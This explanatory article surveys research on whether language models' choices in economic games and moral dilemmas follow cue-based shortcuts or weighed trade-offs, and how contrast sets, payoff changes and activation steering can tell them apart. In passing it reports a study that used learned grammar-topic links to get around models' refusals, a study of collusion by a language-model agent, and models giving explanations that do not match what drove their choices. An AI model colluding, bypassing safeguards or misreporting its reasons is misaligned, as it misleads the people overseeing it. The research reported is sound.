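# Heuristic shortcuts in language models' social and moral decisions, and whether they carry over to new situations

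## What is a heuristic shortcut, and how does it differ from weighing a trade-off?

Language models are computer programs trained on very large amounts of text to continue a passage, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on them. People ask these programs how to treat a colleague or divide an inheritance, and some now spend money and send messages for their users. Researchers have therefore started giving the models the economic games and moral dilemmas that psychologists and economists have long given to people.

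The models often choose sensibly, but they can reach the same choice in different ways. A model may share money because sharing costs little and helps the other person a lot, or because the question contains the word "friend", which goes along with sharing in most human writing. Both lead to the same answer on an ordinary question, so the difference would show only on an unusual one, where the friend is already rich or the gift would ruin the giver.

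A cue is a feature of the text, such as a label or an emotional word, that a decision can depend on. A heuristic is a simple decision rule that uses only part of the available information, and it may work well or badly. A shortcut is a heuristic that relies on a cue that usually accompanies the right reasons, and it fails when one is present without the other. Weighing a trade-off differs from both because enough of one consideration can outweigh another.

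### The games

The best known of the games is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). Two players each decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to cooperate or defect. In the one-shot version they play once, so neither can reward or punish the other afterwards. New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a common set of payoffs, the amounts that each combination of choices earns (the row player's comes first):

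| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns nothing. Each player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. That makes the game a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does.

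*Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2024) describes four other games that come up often. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum with a second player who has no say, and people give away about 20% on average. In the ultimatum game, the second player can reject the proposed split, which leaves both with nothing, and second players take home roughly 40%. In the public goods game, each member of a group decides how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter enlarges and shares out equally. In the trust game, one player sends money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the receiver decides how much to send back.

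Bartoš and Levely (2023) point out in *Measuring Social Preferences in Developing Economies* that a two-player public goods game is a form of prisoner's dilemma. They also report how people typically play. In trust games, senders give half their money on average, and receivers return about 37% of what they receive. In public goods games, contributions start high and then decline, because many people contribute only as long as others do.

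Researchers compare language models with these averages, and some models differ greatly from them. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that people cooperate in 20 to 50% of prisoner's dilemma choices. None of the models in that study fell within this range. Each either cooperated far more than people or never cooperated at all. In the public goods game, seven of eleven models contributed more at the end than at the start, and only one model's contributions declined as people's do. These figures alone cannot show what rule produced the behaviour.

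### Weighing, with numbers

A simple way to write down weighing is to add the two payoffs together, with a discount on the other player's:

value of a choice = own payoff + w × other player's payoff

A selfish player has a w of 0, and a player with a w of 1 cares as much about the other player's winnings as about their own. Fehr and Charness instead use weights that sum to one, with b on the other player's payoff and 1 − b on one's own, so w equals b/(1 − b).

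If the other player cooperates half the time, someone who cooperates earns 3 or 0, an average of 1.5, and the other player gets 3 or 5, an average of 4. Someone who defects earns 5 or 1, an average of 3, and the other player gets 0 or 1, an average of 0.5. Cooperation is the better choice when 1.5 + 4w is more than 3 + 0.5w, which is true when w is above 0.43.

Then change one number. Let mutual defection pay 2 instead of 1. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, since defecting still earns more whatever the other does, but defection has become more attractive and the bar for cooperating goes up:

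| Payoff for mutual defection | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Cooperate when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 + 4w | 3 + 0.5w | w > 0.43 |
| 2 | 1.5 + 4w | 3.5 + w | w > 0.67 |

A chooser with a w of 0.5 cooperates in the first game and defects in the second. Its w is the same in both games, but cooperating means giving up more in the second. A model that follows the rule "cooperate when the word *partner* appears" cooperates in both games if both descriptions contain the word. Someone who saw only the first game couldn't tell the two choosers apart.

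Responding to the label "partner" is not automatically a mistake, because people may care more about a partner than about a stranger, which would raise w itself. The label could also be informative because partners are more likely to cooperate, but that is a weaker reason to rely on it in these games. In the second game, the threshold is 0.67 whatever the other player is likely to do, so a chooser with a w of 0.5 should defect regardless. In the first game, the same chooser has more to gain by defecting as the other player becomes more likely to cooperate, and defects when that probability is above two-thirds.

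Describing real people also takes more than one w. Most people cooperate more readily with those who cooperate, and a single fixed weight produces the opposite. Fehr and Charness's model has one weight for when a player is ahead and another for when the player is behind. For example, a player might give the other's payoff half the total weight when ahead and none when behind. Facing a cooperator, this player values cooperation at 3 and defection at 2.5, and so cooperates. Facing a defector, the player values cooperation at 0 and defection at 1, and so defects. Charness and Rabin's *Understanding Social Preferences* used weights of this kind, plus a further adjustment, to study 1,697 decisions by 467 participants in 29 games. Weighing can therefore be fairly complicated, but it is still weighing because some change in the stakes would change the choice.

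### Rules that make no trade-offs

Psychologists call a rule compensatory if a high score on one attribute can make up for a low score on another. Lexicographic rules do not allow this. They compare options the way a dictionary orders words, using the most important attribute first and the next one only to break a tie.

Suppose two ways of dividing money differ in the total and in the gap between the shares. Option A gives each person $10, and Option B gives one person $9 and the other $15. A compensatory chooser who subtracts a dollar from the total for every dollar of gap scores A at 20 and B at 18, and picks A. A lexicographic chooser who looks at the gap first also picks A. If B is raised to $19 and $25, the gap is still $6 but B's compensatory score rises to 38, so the compensatory chooser switches to B. The lexicographic chooser stays with A, although B would give one person nearly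 twice as much and the other two and a half times as much.

A language model that fails to make trade-offs may be deciding the way people often do. *Heuristic Decision Making* (Kurz-Milcke and Gigerenzer, 2007) cites a review of 45 studies in which people mostly used non-compensatory rules, which involve no trade-offs, and made trade-offs mainly when there were few options and attributes to compare. It also describes a study of smartphone rankings in which, for 57% of respondents, a lexicographic rule predicted new rankings at least as well as a sophisticated statistical model that weighed every feature. In a similar study of computers, the figure was 75%.

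The rule can be hard to infer from choices alone, because a lexicographic rule gives the same answers as an additive one with very lopsided weights. If four yes-or-no attributes carry weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, for example, the last three together never outweigh the first. Kurz-Milcke and Gigerenzer stress that the procedures still differ. Someone using their example heuristic, Take The Best, looks up the attributes in order of how well each predicts the right answer, stops at the first one on which the options differ, and chooses the option it favours, whereas someone using an additive rule looks at every attribute.

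An early experiment shows that the same behavior in a language model can fit both a simple rule and a calculation. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. After the other player defected once, GPT-4 never cooperated again. It could have been following a crude rule about grudges, but a purely selfish player calculating its payoffs would also defect in every round of a game of known length. GPT-4 did exactly that when told that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate. When told that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it went back to cooperating in the third round, so its choices depended on more than the record of defections.

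### Where shortcuts come from

The idea of shortcut learning comes from research on image recognition. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail to transfer to harder conditions. Most rules a network could follow do not fit its training examples. Some fit those examples but fail on new ones of the same kind, which is overfitting. Of the rules that work on both, shortcuts are the ones that fail when the kind of example changes.

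In their toy example, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved, because it had learned their positions. Nothing in the training pictures could have shown it that people wanted it to use shape.

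Models also learn shortcuts from less artificial data. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that recognise cows on grass but not on a beach. BERT, a widely used language model of the time, could beat chance on a test of argument comprehension by detecting the word "not". The example closest to social decisions is an Amazon hiring tool that learned from past human decisions and came to favour men. Removing applicants' names did not help, because the tool could infer gender from details such as the names of women's colleges.

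On this account, a network learns a shortcut only if the data contain a cue that correlates with the right answer and the training method lets the network rely on it. The usual methods tend to allow this because they favour simple patterns and put little pressure on a network to learn anything more once an easy predictor works.

Shortcuts are harder to identify in moral decisions than in telling stars from moons, because people disagree about what a player owes a stranger. Anyone who calls a model's rule a shortcut therefore has to say which reasons the cue stands in for.

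A language model might pick up such rules for social decisions from human text. People write about their choices, and a model that learns to predict their words may reproduce the choices without anything like the original motive. Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023) made this argument in *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* after testing GPT-3.5. They asked it to think of a random number and then guess how many books a bartender owned. Its average guess was 21 with numbers between 10 and 20, and 106 with numbers between 100 and 200. People's averages were 23 and 81. This is good evidence that a model can show a human bias without human psychology, but weaker evidence that the bias comes from text, because developers had also trained the model on human feedback.

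*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) gives newer evidence that models absorb accidental patterns from training text. It identified links that models had learned between a sentence's grammatical form and its subject matter, and used those links to get around the models' refusals. The study did not cover reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate steps before answering.

Language models can also learn shortcuts from training on human approval. Developers show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They fit a second network, the reward model, to predict these preferences, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. If raters tend to like some surface feature, the reward model can learn to reward that feature instead of quality. Length is the standard example, and *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) notes that reward models often give higher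 scores to longer answers that are no more helpful. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) says that raters also reward agreement with their own beliefs, and argues that correcting one such bias can push training towards another. *DynaCF* (2026) explains that training against a biased reward model can amplify the bias.

Some of these cues strongly predict which answer people prefer. *UNMASK* (2026) searched a benchmark of human preferences for such surface features. In the safety section, an apologetic refusal raised an answer's odds of being preferred 161-fold. In the section on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate features reliably predicted the preferred answer. The search examined only the data, so it shows that a shortcut was available but not that any model used it.

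If raters like answers that sound caring, a model could likewise learn to pick whichever option sounds caring in a social dilemma, regardless of its downsides or whom it helps. None of these studies tested this, though, and models do not always learn a rule from an available cue. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) planted tags in the training questions of agents that could search the web or run code. Some tags suggested searching and others suggested code. Search tags placed on factual questions, where searching helps, later triggered needless searches on maths problems, and one tag raised the measure of needless searching by 39.2 on a set of school problems. Code tags placed on maths questions in the same proportion had almost no effect on needless use of code.

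### Shortcuts, useful heuristics and principles

People often run these three together, because all of them can produce the same steady behaviour.

A useful heuristic works well even though it ignores information. One example is splitting things equally, which Kurz-Milcke and Gigerenzer find in children dividing Halloween sweets, in adults' ultimatum offers, and in the retirement savings of Harry Markowitz, who won a Nobel Prize for working out the optimal way to invest. A heuristic becomes a shortcut when someone uses it in a situation it doesn't suit. Kurz-Milcke and Gigerenzer describe a taste test in which experimenters put the better peanut butter into jars with unknown labels. Choosing a familiar brand is normally sensible, but here 73% of people chose the worse peanut butter with the familiar label, and only 20% chose the better one. Similarly, a language model can reasonably split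 things equally until need or effort makes an equal split a bad answer.

A principle held regardless of the consequences differs from a heuristic shortcut, though both can make behaviour insensitive to payoffs. Baron and Spranca's *Protected Values* (1997) deals with values that people refuse to trade against others, especially money. The theory is that such values are absolute rules about actions, not consequences, so the amount at stake should not matter. *What's bad is easy* gives the example of refusing all genetically modified food, whatever the food is and whatever it costs. Someone with such a principle ignores payoffs on purpose. The principle applies to the action itself, whereas a shortcut can depend on a feature such as the word used for it. If the instructions call betrayal "option F", a person who will not betray others still refuses, but a model that reacts to the word "betray"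 may not.

People hold their principles less firmly than they think, however. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people express outrage at trading a sacred value for money but often accept the trade once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. It would therefore be unfair to deny that a model has a principle because its choices change with the wording, unless they change more than people's do.

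*The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout-17B cooperated in practically 100% of prisoner's dilemma rounds when they didn't reason first, however long a history of play they were shown. Under the same conditions, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation fell from 87% with no history to 25% with the longest. The other three models' steady cooperation could come from a fixed response to the game's format, a principle of never defecting, or a trade-off that gives enough weight, w, to the other player's payoff. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, any w above 0.67 favours cooperation whatever the other player does. If the payoff for mutual defection is raised to 2.5 and the opponent cooperates half the time, the threshold rises to 0.82, so a model weighing the trade-off with a w of 0.7 would now defect. A model following the principle or responding to the format would still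 cooperate. Telling those two apart requires changing the wording of the game rather than the payoffs.

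## How can researchers tell a shortcut from a weighed judgement?

Researchers can change either the payoffs or the wording of the options and keep the other fixed. For example, a model might choose an option labelled "share", giving up $10 so that a stranger gets $30. It could be responding to the amounts, responding to the word, or following a principle of always sharing. The table shows what each kind of model would do after each change.

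| Chooser | Label still "share", but the gift now costs $50 and delivers $1 | Still $10 and $30, but the label is now "J" |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs costs against benefits | Stops sharing | Keeps sharing |
| Follows the word "share" | Keeps sharing | Has lost its reason to share |
| Always shares on principle | Keeps sharing | Keeps sharing |

Researchers need both changes, because each one on its own leaves two of the three choosers looking alike.

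The stakes also have to change enough to distinguish weighing from a shortcut. If w is again the weight on the other person's payoff, giving $10 to deliver $30 is worthwhile when w is above 0.33. If the same $10 delivers $20, the threshold rises only to 0.5, so someone weighing the payoffs with a w of 0.8 would still share and could look like someone following a word. If giving $50 delivers $1, the threshold is 50, and hardly anyone weighing the payoffs would share. The new label should also carry no information, since someone weighing the payoffs can have good reason to respond to a word such as "partner".

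### Contrast sets

Research on reading comprehension and similar tasks introduced the idea of changing a test question slightly so that the right answer changes. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) were worried about accidental patterns in test questions. In one well-known collection of sentence pairs, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appeared in pairs where the second sentence followed from the first, so a model could score well by spotting those words.

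Gardner and colleagues had experts edit existing questions by hand. For example, a sentence that correctly describes a picture of two dogs facing each other is changed to say three dogs, which makes it false. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set. They built such sets for ten collections of questions, which took about a week of one person's work per thousand items. Models scored up to 25% lower on these sets than on the original questions.

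They also proposed a stricter score, consistency, which gives credit only if a model gets every item in the set right. Suppose sharing is right in one version of a dilemma and wrong in the other, and both contain the word "share". A model that bases its answer on that word alone will always get exactly one version right. Its accuracy is 50%, which could be mistaken for partial understanding, but its consistency is zero.

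Contrast sets can only reveal failure, as Gardner and colleagues point out. A model that passes may still follow a cue that nobody thought to vary. For moral questions, somebody also has to decide what the right answers are. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) avoids this by checking only whether a model picks out the same moral features of a case after changes that should make no moral difference. It doesn't need a second language model to grade the answers, which would assume that the grader already had the ability being tested. But a model that listed the same features for every case would also pass, so this kind of test still needs some changes that should make a moral difference.

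### Changing the price

Researchers usually use a contrast set to test whether a choice flips. Varying the price of an action over a range shows where the choice flips, which directly measures cost sensitivity. It can also distinguish between explanations that fit the results of ordinary games equally well.

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, fitted a formula for weighing to the dictator-game offers of nine language models that anyone can download, including models from the Mistral, Phi 4 and Llama 4 families. If a player gives away a share p of the pot, the formula is:

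value = (1 − p) − α × (how far ahead the player ends up) − β × (how far behind)

As long as the player is ahead, each 1% of the pot given away narrows the gap by 2% of the pot, so giving more is worthwhile whenever α is above 0.5. The formula therefore predicts an equal split for every α above 0.5 and an offer of nothing for every α below it, apart from some random variation. The rule "always split equally" predicts much the same offers as any α above 0.5.

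Eight of the nine fitted values of α were about 1.5 or higher. Cook and colleagues conclude that most of the models dislike inequality more than people typically do. They also conclude that the models' preferences are consistent, partly because offers hardly changed with the size of the pot. But a larger pot raises the cost and the benefit of giving together, so someone weighing them with this formula and someone splitting by a rule would both ignore the pot's size.

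A change in price would separate them. Suppose a player has $100, and each dollar given away arrives as 25 cents, $1 or $4:

| Each dollar arrives as | Weigher with α = 0.6 gives | "Give half" rule gives | "Make final amounts equal" rule gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | $0 | $50 | $80 |
| $1 | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| $4 | $20 | $50 | $20 |

All three choosers behave the same way in the ordinary game. When gifts lose three-quarters of their value, the weigher keeps the money, the half-giver leaves the recipient with $12.50, and the equaliser gives away $80 so that both end up with $20.

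The fitted weights are a reason to doubt that these models were making weighed judgements. Taken literally, an α above 1 means that a player would throw away its own money, even if nobody else received it, just to stop being ahead. Cook and colleagues did not vary the price of giving, so nobody knows whether the models would do this. It seems more natural to read the weights as a habit of splitting equally.

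A model may respond to price without weighing anything. If it recognises a textbook problem, it could reproduce the textbook answer at each price. Cook and colleagues found that models often referred to the research literature on these games. Researchers can reduce this risk by using unfamiliar games.

### Crossing wording with payoffs

Researchers can compare the influence of wording and payoffs by testing every wording with every payoff and measuring how much of the variation in choices each accounts for. Cook and colleagues did something close to this with wording and pot size. Mistral Small 3.1 offered about 1% of the pot when it was advising the player who made the offer, about 44% when the prompt described the game in the third person and asked it to play that role, and about 16% when the prompt addressed it directly as a player. The prompt's perspective, the pot size and whether the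 prompt asked for a rationale together accounted for 89% of the variation in its offers, and perspective accounted for nearly all of that.

Some of this may be reasonable, since an adviser has a duty to the client that a player doesn't have. The gap between 44% and 16% is harder to defend, because the model was playing the same role for the same amount of money both times.

Percentages of this kind depend on what the experimenter chose to vary. In this invented example, the numbers are how often a model shares:

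| | Gift costs $10 | Gift costs $20 | Gift costs $30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label is "share" | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| Label is "J" | 50% | 30% | 10% |

An experimenter who tests gifts of $10 and $20 finds that the label accounts for 80% of the variation in a model's choices and the amount for 20%. Another who tests the same model with gifts of $10 and $30 finds 50% each. Researchers who claim that wording matters more than payoffs therefore need to report the range of payoffs they tested, and preferably human results on the same questions. These percentages also mislead when the two factors interact, for example if the label matters only when the gift is small.

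### Fitting rules to many choices

With enough choices on varied questions, researchers can compare whole decision rules instead of testing one cue at a time. They fit a weighted rule and a lexicographic rule to some of the choices, then check which better predicts the rest. Testing on separate choices matters because a rule with many adjustable weights can match chance patterns in the data it was fitted to.

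The choices kept back for testing must include some on which the rules disagree. If they were all like the earlier choice between $10 each and a split of $9 and $15, both rules would pick the equal option every time and score the same. Even if one rule clearly scores higher, it is only the best of the rules tested.

Researchers can also train a separate program to predict a model's choices and measure how much each factor contributes to its predictions. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* uses a simpler measure for dilemmas about driverless cars. It estimates how much the chance of sparing someone changes, on average, with each of nine factors, such as age, the number of people at risk and whether they were obeying the law. Such scores help researchers find which factors matter and compare models with people, but they cannot show that a model trades one factor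 off against another. A high score for the number of lives could come from weighing, or from a rule of saving the most lives and using age only to break ties. And if the younger person in every question is also the healthier one, no scoring method can show which factor the model used.

All these rules assume that the model has a stable ranking of the options. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption. Someone who judges A worse than B, and B worse than C, should also judge A worse than C. If they instead judge C worse than A, they cannot be choosing by any single scale of wrongness.

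They gave five models pairs of one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which act was worse. Each act broke one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical safety, giving 21 pairs of principles. They used six groups of descriptions, from severe to mild, and showed each pair in both orders, so each model produced twelve sets of choices. They did not let the models reason first, and they read off the probability of each answer instead of asking repeatedly.

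Wasson and colleagues found that a single ranking of wrongs fitted the models' favoured answers in 36 of the 60 sets. Only 8 sets passed when they required the model to favour the higher-ranked wrong with at least 90% probability in every pair, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2. Swapping the order of the two descriptions changed the ranking, or the way the choices departed from it, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Human judgements also shift with order, but the study did not measure whether they shift less than the models' do.

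Failing the transitivity test is weaker evidence against weighing when the choices are close, since three near-ties of 51 to 49 can form a circle. Passing it is little evidence of weighing, because a lexicographic chooser, which compares options on the most important feature and uses the next only to break ties, would also pass. So would a model that always picked the longer sentence.

### What averages hide

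Averages make it easy to see weighing where there is none. Imagine 100 people choosing between two ways of spending a charity's money. Fifty look only at which option helps more people, thirty only at which is fairer, and twenty only at which reaches the poorest. Nobody makes a trade-off. Yet the group's choices look like this:

| Option A is better on | Option B is better on | People choosing A |
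|---|---|---|
| Number helped | Fairness, poverty | 50 |
| Number helped, fairness | Poverty | 80 |
| Number helped, poverty | Fairness | 70 |
| Fairness, poverty | Number helped | 50 |

A weighted sum with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 fits these results perfectly. The group seems to weigh all three considerations, with numbers counting most.

Researchers could catch the mistake by looking at each person's choices separately or by changing the size of the differences. If option A helped ten times as many people as before, the same fifty would choose it for the number it helps and nobody else would join them, whereas some people would switch in a group that weighed the considerations.

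The same thing can happen with one language model, because researchers usually ask it many times or in many wordings and average the answers. Ma (2026), in *Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation*, had Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, play a dictator game with $20 to transfer. In the 571 rounds where it got the arithmetic right, it gave nothing 200 times and half 371 times. Its average gift was $6.50, or about 32%, which is not far from the human averages of 20 to 28% in different reviews, but it never gave an amount close to that average.

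Wasson and colleagues found a stronger case. When they averaged each model's twelve sets of choices, four of the five models had a clear ranking, with physical harm the worst and disloyalty the least bad. Most people in an earlier study placed those two the same way. But the averaged rankings matched none of the sets that went into them. The researchers also tested whether the choices could come from a mixture of several rankings, as the invented charity group's choices do. The average for Gemini 2.5 Flash passed this test, although none of its twelve sets did.

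### Looking inside the model

Choices alone can't fully show how a language model decides, so some researchers examine the computation that produces them. When a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Probing means checking whether those numbers contain certain information, such as whether the prompt is about giving or taking. Steering means changing the numbers while the model runs to see whether its choice changes.

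Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, did this for the dictator game, also with Llama 3.1 8B. With no special instruction, the model gave away 46% of the money on average. It gave 49% when the prompt called it a "generous" decision maker, and 22% when that one word was changed to "selfish". The researchers then used a tool that breaks activations down into separate features, and picked out the 2,048 features that differed most reliably between the two prompts.

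To test whether these features mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran the "generous" prompt but replaced some features' values with those from the "selfish" run. Replacing the values of about 330 features that tend to be active on multi-step reasoning problems cut giving by 10.3 percentage points. Replacing those of a similar number of features linked to quicker, more associative tasks cut it by 1.0 point, and a random selection of the remaining features cut it by 0.6 points. The features were grouped by which test questions activate them, so the result doesn't establish that the model's generosity comes from deliberation. The researchers themselves warn against reading human-like thinking into the grouping.

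They also combined the differences into a single "generous" direction and added it to the activations in other games. In the trust game, adding the direction raised the share of its money that the model sent from 16% to 43%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 3%. Answers to three arithmetic puzzles hardly changed, so the intervention was not just changing every number the model produced.

This is good evidence that the features influence giving in several games. It is much weaker evidence of weighing, because the direction came from the model's reaction to the words "generous" and "selfish", which are themselves cues. Steering also raised giving when the experimenters multiplied gifts by 0.25 or by 4, but this could result from either greater concern for the recipient or a blanket tendency to give. To separate the two, researchers would need to check whether the steered model still gives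 less when the recipient would get only a fraction of the gift.

A different weakness of probing is that a model can contain information without using it. Ma found that changing the player's gender from male to female moved the activations partly in the direction associated with giving, but this had only a tiny effect on the decision. Wording the instructions in terms of giving rather than taking had a far larger effect, raising the odds of transferring anything 2.9-fold.

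Ma then steered the "female" direction in 1,891 ways, varying the layer and the strength. In 17% of them, being female had a statistically significant effect on how likely a player was to give. That effect was nearly always positive, even when the steering pushed away from "female". The strength of the push was almost unrelated to the result. Chance may explain much of this. Without steering, the estimated effect of being female was already positive but uncertain. If that estimate were exactly right, rerunning the experiment without steering would give a significant positive result about 20% of the time.

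*A Push Down the Mountain* (2026), a study of collusion by a language-model agent, reports a similar gap between detecting a cue and changing a choice. Some features reliably distinguished a neutral request from one framed in terms of losses or gains. Pushing the activations along the framing direction did not change the decision, but pushing them along a different direction did. The paper concludes that framing worked through what built up over the conversation, rather than through a single direction at the moment of choice. A failed attempt at steering therefore doesn't prove that a cue had no effect.

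### Why stated reasons are weak evidence

Researchers cannot rely on a language model's own account of why it made a choice, though asking for one would be much easier than other methods. The model produces explanations in the same way as any other text, and training on human approval favours those that people find convincing, whether or not they describe what drove the choice.

In Cook and colleagues' version of the dictator game, a recipient who rejects an offer gets nothing and the other player keeps the whole pot, so the player making the offer has no reason to worry about rejection. Yet Phi 4 justified offering 40% partly by saying that people commonly accept such offers. Gemma 3 offered nothing or next to nothing, explaining that it was betting the other player would accept something rather than nothing. Acceptance matters to the player making the offer in the ultimatum game, where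 rejection leaves both players with nothing. Here the same irrelevant concern accompanied opposite choices, and we can't tell from the explanations whether the models confused the two games or chose first and then gave a familiar justification.

A model's explanation can also suggest a different disposition from its choice. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, steered Qwen 2.5 7B towards forgiveness, and a second language model rated how forgiving its answers were. In trust games where the other player had previously betrayed it, stronger steering made the model's answers sound more forgiving but its choices less forgiving. It talked about rebuilding confidence and recommended sending a cautious sum of around $30. In another game, where the model had cost someone $100 and could make amends, steering towards altruism tripled the altruism rating but raised the payment by only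 half. Extreme steering can make a small model incoherent, so these results don't show how often ordinary answers mislead. They do show that researchers need to record the model's choices rather than rely on ratings of its explanations.

A model's explanations are still useful evidence about how it decides. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue that tests of moral ability focus too much on final answers and too little on the quality of the reasoning. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) score several parts of that reasoning separately, including whether a model identifies the relevant features of a case and how it weights them. They also object to test cases in which the morally relevant features are already pointed out, because these don't test whether a model can notice them itself. If a model never mentions an important consideration, even when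 asked for everything relevant, there is some reason to doubt that it can take that consideration into account, but mentioning it doesn't show that the model used it.

A model's stated reason for a decision is most useful as a prediction that researchers can test. If the stated reason for giving money is that the recipient was poor, researchers can describe the recipient as rich instead and check whether the model still gives.

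### Testing competence as well as performance

Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities argued more broadly for such tests in *Nature* in February 2026. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the magazine of co-author Joshua May's university, they distinguish moral performance, or giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, or giving those answers on the basis of morally relevant considerations. They argue that competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will keep answering well at scale, on questions nobody has tested. May doubts that current systems have moral competence but thinks future ones might.

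Haas and colleagues' notion of competence is modest because it concerns only what an answer depends on, which experiments can investigate. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that current models would not qualify as competent if competence also required motivation, responsibility and concern for others.

The facsimile problem is that a model may reproduce moral reasoning from its training data without doing any reasoning itself. Psychologists' standard dilemmas, and decades of commentary on them, are all over the internet, so a model may answer one well from memory. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes the problem slightly differently, as imitating the form of moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it. Unfamiliar questions help researchers rule out memorised answers, but to detect unstable commitments they need to ask the same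 question in different forms.

Haas and colleagues recommend both. One of their unusual cases is a man who donates sperm to his son, so that the son raises a child who is genetically his half-sibling. The case resembles incest on the surface, but no relatives have sex, and there is no inbreeding if the mother is unrelated to the family. A model that condemned the arrangement because of inbreeding would be giving a reason that doesn't apply to this case.

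They also want tests that systematically change both morally relevant and irrelevant details. For example, deceiving a spouse is usually wrong but usually fine when it protects a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. The question format should vary too, because models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words.

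Moral disagreement complicates the scoring. Haas and colleagues point out that norms differ between cultures and suggest that tests may need to be designed for particular cultures. A model that answers differently when a question mentions another country could be reacting to an irrelevant word or correctly applying that country's norms. Experimenters have to decide in advance which changes to a question justify a different answer.

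Researchers can also learn little from a single unusual case like the sperm donation, because thoughtful people could disagree about it and an odd answer might have many causes. They could learn more by altering the case. In one version, the family relationships stay the same but the father pressures his reluctant son into accepting. In another, the facts stay the same but the description replaces "father" and "son" by saying that the donor is the intended parent's closest male relative of the previous generation. A model that responds to the reasons should object more strongly to the version with pressure and treat the reworded case like the original. If it drops its objection once the family words are gone, it was probably relying on them.

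## Do emotional cues override costs and facts?

Emotion words are a likely source of shortcuts because they usually appear alongside good reasons for a moral judgment. People tend to mention anger when they describe a betrayal and compassion when they describe helping someone. A language model could therefore learn to condemn whatever comes with anger and approve of whatever comes with compassion. This shortcut would often give the right answer, but it would fail when somebody is angry about something trivial or does harm out of compassion.

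Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, draw on affect-as-information theory, which holds that people often treat their feelings as evidence about whatever they are judging. For example, someone who feels uneasy in a job interview because they skipped breakfast may conclude that the company is a bad one. According to the theory, this happens only if the person thinks the feeling is relevant. A model that responds to emotion therefore judges worse than people only if it responds more than they do, or keeps responding when the costs and facts support a different judgment.

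The simplest way to test this is to tell a model that it feels an emotion. In *EAI* (2024), Mozikov, Severin and colleagues told models such as GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 that they were angry, sad, happy, disgusted or afraid, and then had them play games. In the prisoner's dilemma, anger and fear led to more defection and happiness to more cooperation, as in experiments with people. But in the dictator game, anger lowered the offers of nine of the eleven models tested in English, whereas it had raised offers in the human experiments used for comparison.

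The models may have been acting the way people imagine an angry person acts. That isn't clearly a shortcut, because a model can reasonably read "you are angry" as an instruction to act angry. Later experiments instead asked models how they felt about a situation, or described someone else's feelings to them.

### Paying to punish an unfair split

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, October 2025) compared models with people in a game about punishing unfairness. Two players have earned 30 points together, and Player 1 decides how to divide them. An observer with 10 points of their own sees the split and either accepts it or pays to punish Player 1. Punishment takes away everything Player 1 would have earned and gives nothing to Player 2. The splits ranged from 15:15 to 20:10, and the cost of punishing ranged from 0 to 9 points. Each participant faced all 60 combinations, with a new pair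 of players each time.

An observer who cares only about their own money should never pay to punish. Caring about the other players' earnings wouldn't give the observer a reason to pay either, because punishment makes Player 1 poorer and Player 2 no richer. Anyone who pays must value fairness itself or unfair people getting what they deserve.

That value can still be part of a trade-off. Suppose an observer will pay up to 1 point for every point of difference between the two shares. A 16:14 split has a difference of 2, so the observer punishes it only if the cost is 2 or less. A 20:10 split has a difference of 10, so the observer punishes it at any price in the game. An observer who followed the rule "punish every unequal split" would pay 9 points in both cases.

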